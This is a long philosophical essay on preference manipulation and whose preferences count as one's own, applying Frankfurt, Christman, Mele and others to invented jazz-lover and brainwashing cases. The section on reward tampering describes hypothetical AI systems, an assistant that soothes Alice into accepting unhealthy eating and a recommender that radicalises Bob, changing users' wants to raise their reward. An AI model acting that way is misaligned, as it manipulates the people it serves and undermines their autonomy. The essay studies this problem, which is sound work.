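# Preference manipulation and reward tampering: when changing what people want undermines their agency

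## What it means to change what someone wants

Preference manipulation is influence that changes what a person wants by means other than honest persuasion or open force. Philosophers discuss it in work on autonomy, and economists and decision theorists in work on preference change. Artificial intelligence researchers have encountered a closely related problem, reward tampering, in which a system earns a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score. Most changes in what people want are harmless, and many are welcome, but it is hard to identify the ones that leave a person less in charge of their own life.

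Nora Ammann (2023) argued in *Premise one* that human values are malleable. In the next essay in her series, she asks which changes are acceptable and describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert he attends with a friend. He suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first, but eventually he loves the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs on her until she loves it too. Finley has no opinion about jazz, but a recommender system, the software that picks which videos a platform shows, keeps serving clips about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books on the subject. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*,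 say that something similar already happens when a weekend of YouTube recommendations turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan.

Most people would accept what happened to Daniel and object to what happened to Elsa, but are unsure about Finley. The love of jazz itself cannot explain the difference, because all three end up with the same harmless enthusiasm. This argument depends partly on assuming that they end up the same, since a real Elsa's love of jazz would probably come with devotion to the cult.

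### Preferences, values and the person who has them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks X above Y. Decision theorists write this as X ≻ Y. When Daniel changes, he comes to rank an evening of jazz above some other evening he used to prefer. In the 1930s the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, with no mention of the mind. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, instead treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. Their view is more useful here because forcing a man at gunpoint to sit through a concert changes his behaviour without changing what he wants. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use a broader definition that includes automatic, unconscious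 likings, which a person may acquire without noticing.

A value is a deeper and more stable preference that guides many choices. Kanwal and Tran describe a series of layers that runs from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to values. Ammann sorts changes of value by what happens to the old one. Anna stops eating meat because she now thinks differently about animals, so a new value replaces an old one. Bob still prizes courage but comes to prize compassion too. Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones. The jazz lovers resemble Bob because they gain something and give nothing up, which makes it more striking that Elsa's story disturbs people so much.

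People also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker, for example, may wish they didn't want cigarettes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that such higher-order desires distinguish persons from other agents, because only persons care which of their motives move them. Franklin and colleagues add that people also care how their preferences are changed. A smoker who wants to lose the craving might still refuse to let a hypnotist remove it. Daniel has a higher-order preference from the start, since he wants to like jazz before he likes it. Nothing in the stories suggests that Elsa or Finley has such a wish.

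Agency is the capacity to choose and act on one's aims. Autonomy is self-government, which requires more than agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom concerns whether a person can act on a desire, while autonomy concerns whether the desire is independent and authentically theirs. A person can be autonomous in general but not in one part of life, as an addicted smoker is. Most philosophers also want a workable account of autonomy to count most healthy adults as autonomous, which limits how strict it can be. If any outside influence disqualified a preference, nobody would be autonomous, because every adult's tastes are shaped partly by parents, friends and chance.

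### Changing something other than the preference

Much influence leaves a person's preferences alone and works on something nearby. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate standard decision theory with a student who is deciding whether to apply to a university. She thinks the chance of acceptance is 0.4. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to her, applying in vain is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. The expected utility of applying, which is the value of each result weighted by its probability, is therefore

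0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2,

and since 2 is more than 0, she should apply.

Suppose somebody would rather she did not apply. He could change her beliefs by persuading her that her chance of getting in is only 0.3. The sum would then be −1, and she would not apply. He could remove the option by getting the course cancelled. He could block this one choice by dragging her to a party on the night of the deadline, which would leave her wants and beliefs unchanged. Or he could change her preference, so that getting in is worth 10 to her instead of 20. The sum would then be −2, and again she would not apply.

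In each case the student doesn't apply, but her position differs greatly between them. If he lied to her about her chances, learning the truth would lead her to apply. If he got the course cancelled or took her to the party, she still wants the place and has a grievance. If he changed her preference, she has no remaining motive to apply, and she may have no complaint.

In practice, beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities will stop buying it if she stops believing that it does, though only her belief has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call preferences of this kind derived, and contrast them with fundamental ones, which rest on no further preference. Information can change fundamental preferences too. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a sociable person who learns from a letter that someone he loved has died, and who loses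 his taste for company. His fundamental preference has changed, even though he has not learned that parties are a poor means to some other end.

Some economists have doubted that fundamental preferences ever change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction and fashion, the obvious counterexamples, fit a model with fixed tastes. On their account, people always want "euphoria" or social distinction, and only the cost of producing it varies. They could say that Daniel always wanted pleasure and merely discovered that jazz provides it. Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper, constant value behind any change, and that a method that can explain everything explains nothing. Her reply seems right, but it matters less here than one might expect, because what the cult did to Elsa looks no better if we say that she always sought pleasure and the cult changed where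 she finds it.

### What a person can lose

Theories of autonomy usually require competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which means that a person's desires are their own. Many also require that the person be able to reconsider those desires. Tampering with what someone wants might therefore damage their ability to choose and act, their ownership of their aims, or their ability to revise those aims later. These harms often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

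A year later, Elsa books musicians, learns the trumpet, draws up budgets and persuades sponsors. She acts intentionally and for reasons, and she does it well. By the standard philosophical theory, on which an action is intentional when the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way, she has full agency. The philosopher Alfred Mele, who defends that theory, points out that it is meant to explain only intentional action and leaves autonomous action as a separate question. Elsa's competence doesn't make the aim her own. If anything, it makes the cult's work more effective, since all her skill now serves a goal that other people picked for her. By contrast, if Daniel were in prison with no music, he would lose only the power to act on his love of jazz, which would be as much his own as before.

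A person can lose ownership of a desire and the ability to revise it together, or lose only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a person who has lost both, because her education took away her ability to question her own attitudes and her "programmers" now in effect govern her. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI delegate that faithfully pursues a person's stated objective while narrowing their capacity to change it. Suppose Daniel tells an assistant to fill his evenings with jazz, and it does so in a way that stops other music and other invitations from reaching him. The aim is still his, but he is less likely to find out if he tires of jazz. Elsa, by contrast, might leave the cult and recover her ability to doubt, but the love of jazz she then examines would still be the one the cult gave her.

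Philosophers disagree about whether a fixed aim is a loss. Some hold that a self-governing person must be able to change her mind when she finds good reason to. Strict coherentists, who hold that autonomy consists in harmony between a person's motives and her own point of view, deny this. They think someone can be autonomous while moved by a desire so central to who she is that she could not even will to resist it. A mother who could not stop caring about her child is a hard case for anyone who disagrees. But her devotion did not come from someone setting out to disable her judgment. The indoctrinated student's loss seems to be that somebody took away her capacity to change her mind, more than the fact that she will not change it.

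### Why the result is a poor guide

When an influence changes what someone wants, we can't judge it by the obvious test of whether it left them with more of what they want, because it has also changed the standard that the test applies. Economists use a similar test when they measure welfare by the satisfaction of preferences. Elsa is delighted with her life now, but before she joined she would have been appalled at the prospect. Daniel is delighted too, so we can't distinguish their cases by whether they are happy with their lives.

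In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system that can either show Bob conspiracy content, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Bob now wants the system never to show him this content, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become one, he would want the system always to show it, even if he were to stop believing. No way of running the system is best by both sets of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call this kind of situation normatively ambiguous. They also observe that if the story is changed but the mathematics is kept the same, the influence may then seem desirable. If so, even precise measurements of both sets of preferences cannot settle whether the system should influence Bob.

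One old remedy is to correct preferences before counting them, by asking what a person would want after calm, well-informed and error-free deliberation. Franklin and colleagues argue that ranking calm deliberation above strong feeling already takes a side on which preferences deserve authority, and some people believe they learn what they truly want when their emotions are running high. A deep enough influence could also change a person's view of which preferences deserve authority.

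For these reasons, many authors ask how a preference changed rather than whether the new preference is good. Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it applies to procedures. A voter can think the new mayor is terrible and still accept the election result. Similarly, a preference change is legitimate if it comes about in an acceptable way, whatever one thinks of the resulting preference. An advantage of this approach is that the facts about how a change happened don't depend on what the person now wants. Whether the cult drugged Elsa, for example, does not depend on how she feels about jazz today. Ammann's own criterion is the extent to which the person directs the change and can halt it. By this criterion, Daniel's change is more legitimate than Elsa's, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

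Asking about process doesn't fully solve the problem. Elsa may have come to approve of the cult's methods along with its music, in which case her standard for judging processes has changed too. This seems a smaller worry than the original one, since outsiders can still find out what the cult did and compare it with what she would once have agreed to. A more serious objection is that a test of process will sometimes rule out a good result. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone on earth peaceful overnight. Strict coherentists reject the question about process altogether, because they think the origin of a person's attitudes has no bearing on whether she governs herself.

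A concern with how preferences change still leaves room for deliberate influence. Kanwal and Tran point to schools that set out to teach fairness and public health campaigns against smoking, which both shape preferences on purpose and have wide approval. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore says that AI developers should ensure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. A recommender that detected Daniel's boredom at his first concert and never showed him jazz again would also have failed him.

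### When approval is the score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to collect more of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) defines reward tampering as a system changing its objective to match the world, instead of changing the world to match its objective. For example, a system whose task is to label pictures could learn to give the right labels, or it could tamper with the objective so that every label counts as right. Everitt and Hutter distinguish this from reward gaming, where the system exploits a mistake in the scoring rule without changing the rule.

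When a system's score comes from a person's approval, the system can raise it by giving the person more of what they want, or by changing the person until they approve of what they get. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It supports her in eating badly, and Alice ends up sincerely satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

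## Endorsement and history as tests of whose preference it is

By the end of her story, Alice no longer minds eating badly, and none of her other attitudes conflict with this. Under the endorsement test, a preference is a person's own if it fits the rest of their present attitudes, wherever it came from, so Alice's preference is hers. Under the historical test, it also matters how she came to have the preference, and the fact that an assistant soothed away her worries may count against its being hers. Philosophers developed both tests mainly in disputes about free will and moral responsibility. Their arguments apply only partly to preference change, since it may be fair to blame someone for acting on a desire that somebody else gave them.

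### Wanting to want

*Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) reconstructs Frankfurt's 1971 version of the endorsement test stage by stage. The test starts by distinguishing first-order desires from second-order desires, which are desires about other desires. A smoker's craving is a first-order desire, and the wish to be rid of it is a second-order one. Someone can also have a second-order desire to feel a craving out of curiosity, without wanting to act on it. A person has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt thought that a person has free will when they can have the will they want.

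Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire, but he acts on the craving anyway. Frankfurt said that a force other than the addict's own moves him to take the drug. The wanton addict may have the same pair of desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on, so for him the question of free will does not arise. The willing addict could not resist the craving if he tried, but he is glad to have it. Frankfurt held that this addict's will is not free, because he would have acted on the craving whatever he thought of it, but that he still takes the drug "of his own free will" and may be morally responsible for doing so. As the philosopher Scanlon explains it, the willing addict lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants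 to act on.

The willing addict is the most important case for preference change. Frankfurt thinks the addict's approval makes the craving his own, even though it does not control the craving. Rostbøll points out that the 1971 article is inconsistent about what a free will requires. In some passages the person must have been able to have a different will, while in others harmony between the levels of desire seems to be enough. Frankfurt's later work relies on harmony alone. If Frankfurt had kept the stronger requirement, the endorsement test would give some protection against manipulators, because anyone they had left unable to want anything else would fail it.

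On Frankfurt's account, it takes much more to disown a desire than to own one. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) imagines suddenly finding in himself a desire to kill a son he loves. Because he recoils from it, he argues, he doesn't really want to kill his son, and the desire gives him no reason to do so, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. But people accept most of their desires without noticing, and they can do so with weary resignation as well as enthusiasm. Being identified with the contents of one's own mind is, he says, "simply the default condition". By that standard, Finley, who never thought about the matter, owned the love of jazz as soon as it appeared, unless something in Finley resisted it.

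In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson proposed a different test of which desires are a person's own. As Whittingham describes it in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, Watson divides the mind into two systems. The valuational system contains a person's long-term ends and principles, and the motivational system contains their desires, whose varying strengths determine what they actually do. On this view, someone who keeps chasing short-term pleasures while neglecting the family and career they value is unfree, because the desires that move them conflict with their values. The proposal is attractive because a judgment that something is worth doing more plausibly represents a person's own view than a further desire does.

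Endorsement is also too strict a test in some ordinary cases. Suppose a man thinks his jazz evenings are a waste of time but delights in them every week. It would be strange to tell him that the love of jazz is not his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for any account on which people must approve of what belongs to them, since everyone has authentic traits that they don't fully approve of. If identifying with a trait only means acknowledging that one has it, the test is too lenient, because people can acknowledge an addiction, or an attitude that somebody imposed on them, while wishing it gone. Frankfurt's resigned acceptance falls somewhere between acknowledgment and approval, which makes it more realistic than approval but also much easier for a manipulator to bring about.

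### What makes the higher desire one's own?

Watson also raised the best-known objection to Frankfurt. He asked why someone could not be a wanton about their second-order desires too, simply finding that they have them. Say that Elsa loves jazz and wants to love it. If wanting to love it makes the love hers, then presumably that second-order desire must also be hers. She could endorse it through a third-order desire, but that one would need a fourth. Either the series never ends or it ends at a desire she has not endorsed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* observes that, in the second case, her self-government rests on something she does not govern.

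Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by making a "decisive commitment" to a desire. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) quotes Watson's reply that this only means refusing to move to a higher order, and "This is arbitrary." Frankfurt then compared the commitment to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could check the sum forever, but nobody would call it arbitrary if she stopped once she had no doubt left and expected every further check to agree. Similarly, a person can commit herself to a desire without being arbitrary once she finds no conflict and expects that further reflection would only confirm the commitment.

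This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but the comparison with arithmetic supports Frankfurt less than it seems to. A sum has a correct answer whatever the person adding it thinks, and repeated checks are useful because they tend to find it. If someone had tampered with her grasp of numbers so that she made the same mistake each time, the agreement between her checks would be worthless. In Frankfurt's theory, there is no independently correct answer about which desires are hers. Agreement shows only that she has no conflicting attitudes now, and a competent brainwasher would have removed any conflict.

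By 1992 Frankfurt had changed his answer, because a person can also make a decision that she isn't satisfied with. He now said that she must be satisfied with the desire that does the endorsing. He defined satisfaction as "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" her condition. Since an absence is not a further act or judgment, it needs no endorsement, and the regress stops.

Rostbøll accepts that satisfaction stops the regress, but he rejects this solution because it makes the satisfied person look much like the wanton. She has no interest in changing which of her desires moves her, much as the wanton has no interest in which of his does. Frankfurt could reply that she, unlike the wanton, has higher-order desires. That is a real difference, but it does not answer Rostbøll's main point that her contentment may simply have happened to her, or may come from an inability to want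 anything else. He argues that we need to know how she came to be satisfied before we can call her free. Alice's assistant produced this kind of contentment in her.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele devised a case in which a person's desires are in complete harmony but were instilled by brainwashing. Cyr retells it in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years, and is sure that long days in the office would destroy the breadth and richness of her life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and a team of brainwashers. The brainwashers instil Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and erase every value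 that competes with it. Beth then stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

Beth now matches Ann in every respect that matters to the endorsement test. If Ann has the right second-order volitions, Watson's value judgments or Frankfurt's satisfaction, so does Beth, and any new psychological condition that someone proposes will apply equally to both. Yet most people want to say that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's is not. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, uses "internal condition" for everything about a person's psychology at a given time except how it came to be that way. Ann and Beth share the relevant part of that condition, so if the verdicts on them differ, the difference must lie in their histories.

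Frankfurt maintains that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire then, so far as his responsibility goes, "it really does not matter how he got that way". He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they partly cause them. Instead, he thinks people become responsible for a character by taking responsibility for it, whoever or whatever produced it. He adds that causes outside our control, or even blind chance, could produce the inner harmony that he thinks constitutes a free will, and that such causes limit our power but not our freedom.

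This is partly right. Nobody builds a character from nothing, and Ann's diligence must also have come from somewhere, perhaps from an ambitious father or a lucky first term at university. If a preference were a person's own only when nothing outside her control had shaped it, Ann's would be no more her own than Beth's.

Frankfurt also requires that a desire be fairly well integrated with the rest of the person's psychology. This rules out desires planted by crude interference. If the brainwashers had given Beth a craving for overwork but left her old values in place, the craving would clash with them and would not count as hers. But if they also removed the old values, it would count. It follows that the more of Beth's old values the dean destroys, the stronger the case that the new ones are hers, which is very hard to believe. A defender might answer that real brainwashing is never so thorough,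 and that a real Beth would remember her free evenings and wonder what had become of them. That is probably true, and it explains why the test works tolerably well in ordinary life, but it doesn't explain why the new desires should count as Beth's when the brainwashing is complete.

A reviewer of Mele's *Manipulated Agents* (2019) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that Frankfurt could reply that a manipulated woman doesn't really identify with her new desire, because she is not herself that day. But if she is "not herself" because she was manipulated, this reply is the historical test in Frankfurt's terms.

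Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends the substance of Frankfurt's view in a different way. He takes another of Mele's versions of the story, in which the manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. He thinks we could blame her if she then maliciously injured somebody, because blame responds to the good or ill will that people show towards others. Beth shows ill will because she knows that what she wants will hurt someone without justification, and she treats wanting it as reason enough. Her victim need not find out how she acquired that ill will before resenting it. Talbert moves the discussion from higher-order desires to what a person treats as a reason, because appealing to higher-order desires raises the question of where the highest one got its authority.

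He may well be right about blame, but it doesn't follow that the values are Beth's own in the sense that matters for self-government. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, argues that autonomy and responsibility are closely connected, but the connections he lists run from autonomy to responsibility: an autonomous agent is a responsible one, and more autonomy brings more responsibility. None of them implies that everyone who is responsible for an action governs herself in doing it. In the original story Beth hurts nobody, and the person with a grievance is Beth as she was before the change. We can give the changed Beth full credit for the manuscript review without addressing what the dean took from her earlier self.

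### Asking how the preference arose

John Christman's historical test, which he first published in 1991, keeps Frankfurt's idea of reflection and directs it at the process by which a desire developed. Knutzen and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between them supply its main parts. A preference is a person's own if:

1. the person accepts how it came about, or would not disavow it on becoming aware of its source;
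2. the reflection that leads to this result is free of distorting influences;
3. the reflection is rational in a thin sense, which requires the person's beliefs and desires to cohere but does not require them to be correct.

The acceptance can be hypothetical. Hardly anybody has reviewed the origins of their taste in music, and Christman doesn't expect them to. His test is how they would respond if they did.

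Suppose somebody tells Beth what the dean did. She now values philosophy above nearly everything, so she could reasonably say that the brainwashing was the best thing that ever happened to her career. She would then satisfy the first clause, and since her beliefs and desires cohere, she satisfies the third. The verdict therefore depends on the second clause. Beth is sober, well informed and as clever as ever, so nothing distorts her reflection if distortion means damage to her ability to think. She fails the clause only if replacing the values with which a person judges also counts as distortion. Christman's test needs that broader reading to give the expected answer about Beth, but the broader reading is harder to state without simply listing the influences one already dislikes.

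The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two other difficulties. A person might freely accept a process that leaves her without autonomy. Or she might endorse a desire while rejecting the way someone forced it on her. For example, a pianist whose father locked her in a room with the piano for four hours a day might think what he did was monstrous but still love playing and refuse to give it up. If Christman's first clause requires her to accept the process, it implies that her love of the piano is not her own, and most pianists in her position would disagree.

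Mele's historical condition does not depend on what the changed person would say. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, he was concerned with attitudes that people acquire in a way that bypasses their capacities for control over their mental lives, without having arranged this themselves, and that they are then practically unable to shed. Someone who changes her mind after an argument has used those capacities. Beth never had the chance to use hers. The current version of the condition, which Mele restates in 2025, is narrower and concerns actions. A person does not act freely, and is not responsible for what she does, if all of the following are true:

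1. For years, until the manipulation, her values ruled out her acquiring even a desire to do this sort of thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed her values and made the action attractive.
4. As a result, either she cannot bring herself to do otherwise, in the way that Martin Luther said he could do no other, or she can do otherwise only because of values that the manipulators gave her and that are radically unlike the ones they erased.

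The clauses fit another of Mele's stories, in which an exceptionally kind woman, who worked hard to become kind, wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer and acts on them. They do not obviously fit Beth. She was already a philosopher, and nothing suggests that her old values stopped her from even wanting to referee a paper after dinner. If they didn't, the first clause is false of her, and the condition doesn't settle whether she is responsible for the manuscript review. This does not contradict Mele, who offers the clauses as sufficient to defeat responsibility, not as necessary. The 1995 condition does cover Beth, though it leaves readers to work out what bypassing is. Mele made the later condition safer and more precise, but it covers little besides overnight reversals of character.

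### Being able to respond to reasons

Other philosophers focus on whether a person can recognise and act on reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza combine this with a historical requirement. They object to what they call mesh theories, on which it is enough that a person's desires mesh with how she wants to be moved, because any process, including brainwashing, could have produced the mesh. In their own theory, the psychological mechanism that leads to an action must respond to reasons and must be the agent's own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which Mele describes as having certain beliefs. She must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world and as a fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment, and both beliefs must rest appropriately on her evidence. Children typically come to see themselves this way as they learn what their actions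 lead to and how people respond.

Fischer and Ravizza can therefore say that Beth took responsibility over many years for her old decision-making mechanism, but not for the one the brainwashers installed. But she may not have a new mechanism. She still deliberates much as she always did, and only the values she deliberates from have changed. If the mechanism is just ordinary deliberation, she made it her own long ago.

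Mele challenges the requirement that the beliefs have the right source. He describes Phil, a kind man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target for praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief without drawing on anything in his experience. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and for once he thinks he deserves some credit. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he has not properly taken responsibility, because the belief is not based on his evidence. Few readers will conclude that he deserves no credit for the work. The implanted belief did not change his kindness, which suggests that people object to Beth's case more because of what the brainwashers overwrote than because they implanted something.

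Susan Wolf's theory depends less on history. Her best-known example is JoJo, who was raised by a vicious dictator and so cannot recognise that his own cruelties are wrong. As Talbert notes, JoJo's childhood excuses him only because it left him unable to recognise this. If it had left his moral understanding intact, Wolf would not object to holding him responsible. In Beth's case, the answer depends on what the brainwashers installed. If they made her a duplicate of Manson, she may have lost the ability to see other people's pain as a reason for anything, and she would then fail the test. If they made her a duplicate of Ann, she can recognise whatever Ann can, so she governs herself if Ann does. This result will disappoint anyone who wanted to know whether the dean had stolen something from Beth, because he took her aims but left her capacities alone.

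### Children, instant people and implanted reflection

Upbringing is a problem for every historical test. Parents instil values in children who have not agreed to this and do not yet have a standpoint from which they could agree. Frankfurt thinks small children are wantons, who follow whichever impulse is strongest. If people's values are their own only when they were in a position to accept or resist them, then nobody's earliest values are their own, and neither are the later values they choose based on those.

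Christman's hypothetical clause partly answers this, because it requires only that the adult would not reject her parents' methods on reflection, not that she approved of them at age three. But the adult reflects with standards she owes partly to the same parents, so if a cult raises a child thoroughly enough, she will grow up to accept how she was raised. The test again needs its second clause to exclude her. Mele's 2025 condition handles ordinary parents easily, since they erase no long-standing values for which the child was already responsible. But a child born into a cult has no such values to erase either, so the condition doesn't apply to her. Wolf's theory handles her case better if the cult has left her unable to appreciate reasons for living any other way.

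Cyr turns the point about childhood into an argument against all historical tests. If anyone is ever responsible for anything, they must have performed a first responsible action, and that action came from a character that was entirely a matter of luck. Cyr sees no relevant difference between such a person and Beth, who also acts from a character she had no part in making, so Beth can be responsible too. Cyr still thinks history matters, because luck reduces control and less control means less responsibility. Beth is therefore responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann is for similar work. Cyr compares this to learning about a film villain's childhood, which usually makes us judge him less harshly without excusing him. People gain control over an inherited character gradually, by reflecting on it and acting to change it, and the new Beth has not had time to do this.

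Beth and a young person making her first responsible choices could each truthfully say that she has her current values and has done nothing yet to shape them, so Cyr's comparison holds to that extent. But only Beth could add that she once had other values, which she had spent years refining, and that someone removed them. Cyr's argument is a good one about how much control the two have over what they do next, but it doesn't address this difference.

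Cyr's graded view has an advantage with sudden changes in values that nobody engineered. Marcela Herdova argues that people cannot rationally choose a major change in their own values for the reasons that would justify it, which would make such changes resemble manipulation. Cyr accepts the resemblance. His example is a despicable man who has a religious conversion and then does something good. Giving the convert no credit seems harsh, but giving him as much as someone who worked for years to become good seems too generous. Daniel's case is milder, but he too could not fully know what was worth loving in jazz until he loved it.

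Philosophers have also imagined people with no past. Mele's Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs, desires and values and a robust ability to shed any of them. If she is possible, Mele thinks, she could have her values autonomously from her first moment. He has never claimed that she is possible, and Donald Davidson's theory of thought implies that a being with her origin would have no thoughts. Mele also describes a less magical case, the "minuteling". Technicians grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years, and then give it the complete psychology of an actual person, including copies of that person's memories. It wakes, faces a serious moral decision, and dies within a minute. Mele takes no position on whether it is responsible for what it decides.

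These cases threaten only theories that require a certain kind of past. Fischer and Ravizza's may be one, if the beliefs involved in taking responsibility must come partly from the results of earlier actions. Mele requires only that a certain kind of past be absent, and Athena meets that requirement because she has no past. He could add that an agent must have acted at least once before, but he thinks we would learn very little about responsibility from this. Mele's weaker requirement seems sensible, and it makes little difference in practice, since every actual person has a history that someone can look into.

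It is a more serious problem if somebody has implanted the reflection itself, because this can happen without magic or cloning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that oppression or manipulation can taint people's judgments about themselves as much as their everyday choices. Christman's second clause is meant to deal with this, but it needs a principle for telling distorting influences from harmless ones. The encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy objects more generally that theories which merely stipulate which influences interfere with reasoning do not explain why those influences threaten self-government and others do not. Wolf and her allies can offer the principle that an influence distorts reflection if it makes a person less sensitive to the reasons there are. They must then say what counts as a good reason, which Christman wanted to avoid. Some philosophers draw the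 bleaker conclusion that every cause beyond a person's control is as damaging as brainwashing.

### The three jazz lovers

The table applies each test to Daniel, who set out to like jazz; Elsa, whom the cult drugged and indoctrinated; and Finley, whose recommender kept serving clips. None of these philosophers wrote about these cases, so the verdicts are inferred from their theories.

| Is the love of jazz their own? | Daniel | Elsa | Finley |
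|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: acceptance without inner conflict | Yes | Yes, once she is satisfied with it | Yes, by default |
| Watson: fit with the person's values | Yes | Yes, if she judges it worthwhile | Yes, unless Finley thinks it a waste of time |
| Christman: no rejection of the process on undistorted reflection | Yes | No, if the cult still distorts her reflection | Depends on how Finley would react to learning how the feed worked |
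| Mele (1995): no unsought bypassing that leaves an attitude unsheddable | Yes | No, while she cannot shed it | Probably yes |
| Mele (2025): the four clauses | No objection | Probably no objection | No objection |
| Fischer and Ravizza: a mechanism of one's own that responds to reasons | Yes | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Wolf: ability to appreciate reasons | Yes | Depends on what the cult did to her judgment | Yes, unless the watching became compulsive |

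Daniel passes every test. Elsa passes Frankfurt's and Watson's for the same reason Beth does. More surprisingly, Mele's four clauses don't apply to her liking for jazz, because her old values never ruled it out, even though she didn't have it before. The clauses might apply to other things the cult taught her, such as contempt for her family, if she had once been incapable of it. Mele designed his condition for people whose values someone has reversed. It is of little use when someone instills a preference where there was none, as a good deal of everyday influence on taste does.

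Finley's case depends on how Finley would react to learning why the clips kept coming, which the story leaves out. Finley might shrug, but might equally be annoyed with the platform and still go to a concert that night, like the pianist who condemns her father and keeps playing. Under Christman's first clause, the annoyed Finley's love of jazz is not Finley's own, which seems wrong even if Finley is right about the platform. The problem is using one test to decide both whether a change was legitimate and whose preference it now is. Over time, a preference that was instilled illegitimately can become the person's own. If Elsa leaves the cult, learns what it did to her, lives without the drugs for several years and still puts on a record in the evening, her love of jazz seems to be her own, even though the cult was wrong to give it to her.

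## Whether it matters that another agent caused the change

Suppose that a contaminant in her town's water, rather than the cult's drug, had given Elsa exactly the same love of jazz, and that nobody had planned this or gained from it. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss a more violent pair of cases. Sally, Mele's kind woman, wakes up with a killer's values because psychologists replaced her own in the night. Natalie was just as kind, but a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changed her values in the same way. Each woman deliberates, decides to kill a neighbour and does it.

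Frankfurt and Watson consider only how a desire fits with the rest of a person's mind, and Wolf considers only whether the person can appreciate reasons, so their tests cannot distinguish Sally from Natalie. Mele's 1995 condition doesn't distinguish them either, because a storm can bypass a person's control over her mental life as completely as psychologists can. Christman's test might distinguish the two versions of Elsa, since she might not mind learning that a chemical leak had changed her but be furious to learn that a cult had. But her fury would show that she objects to what the cult did, and the leak could still have reduced her agency just as much.

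### Professor Plum and the goddess's zygote

Philosophers have mostly approached this question through the debate about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think people could be free and responsible in a deterministic universe. Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, thinks they could not, and argues from four cases in which Professor Plum kills a woman named White for his own advantage. Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every case, and only the origin of his reasoning varies. In Pereboom's description, quoted in Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011), Plum's desire to kill is not irresistible, it conforms to his second-order desires, and he would have chosen differently in some situations where the selfish reasons were different.

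1. Neuroscientists created Plum and can alter his brain directly. They use this power to produce the selfish reasoning that leads him to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and then left him alone.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum grew up in the ordinary way, in a universe where determinism is true.

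Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom says the best explanation of the first verdict is that a deterministic process produced the action, which is also true of the ordinary Plum in the fourth case.

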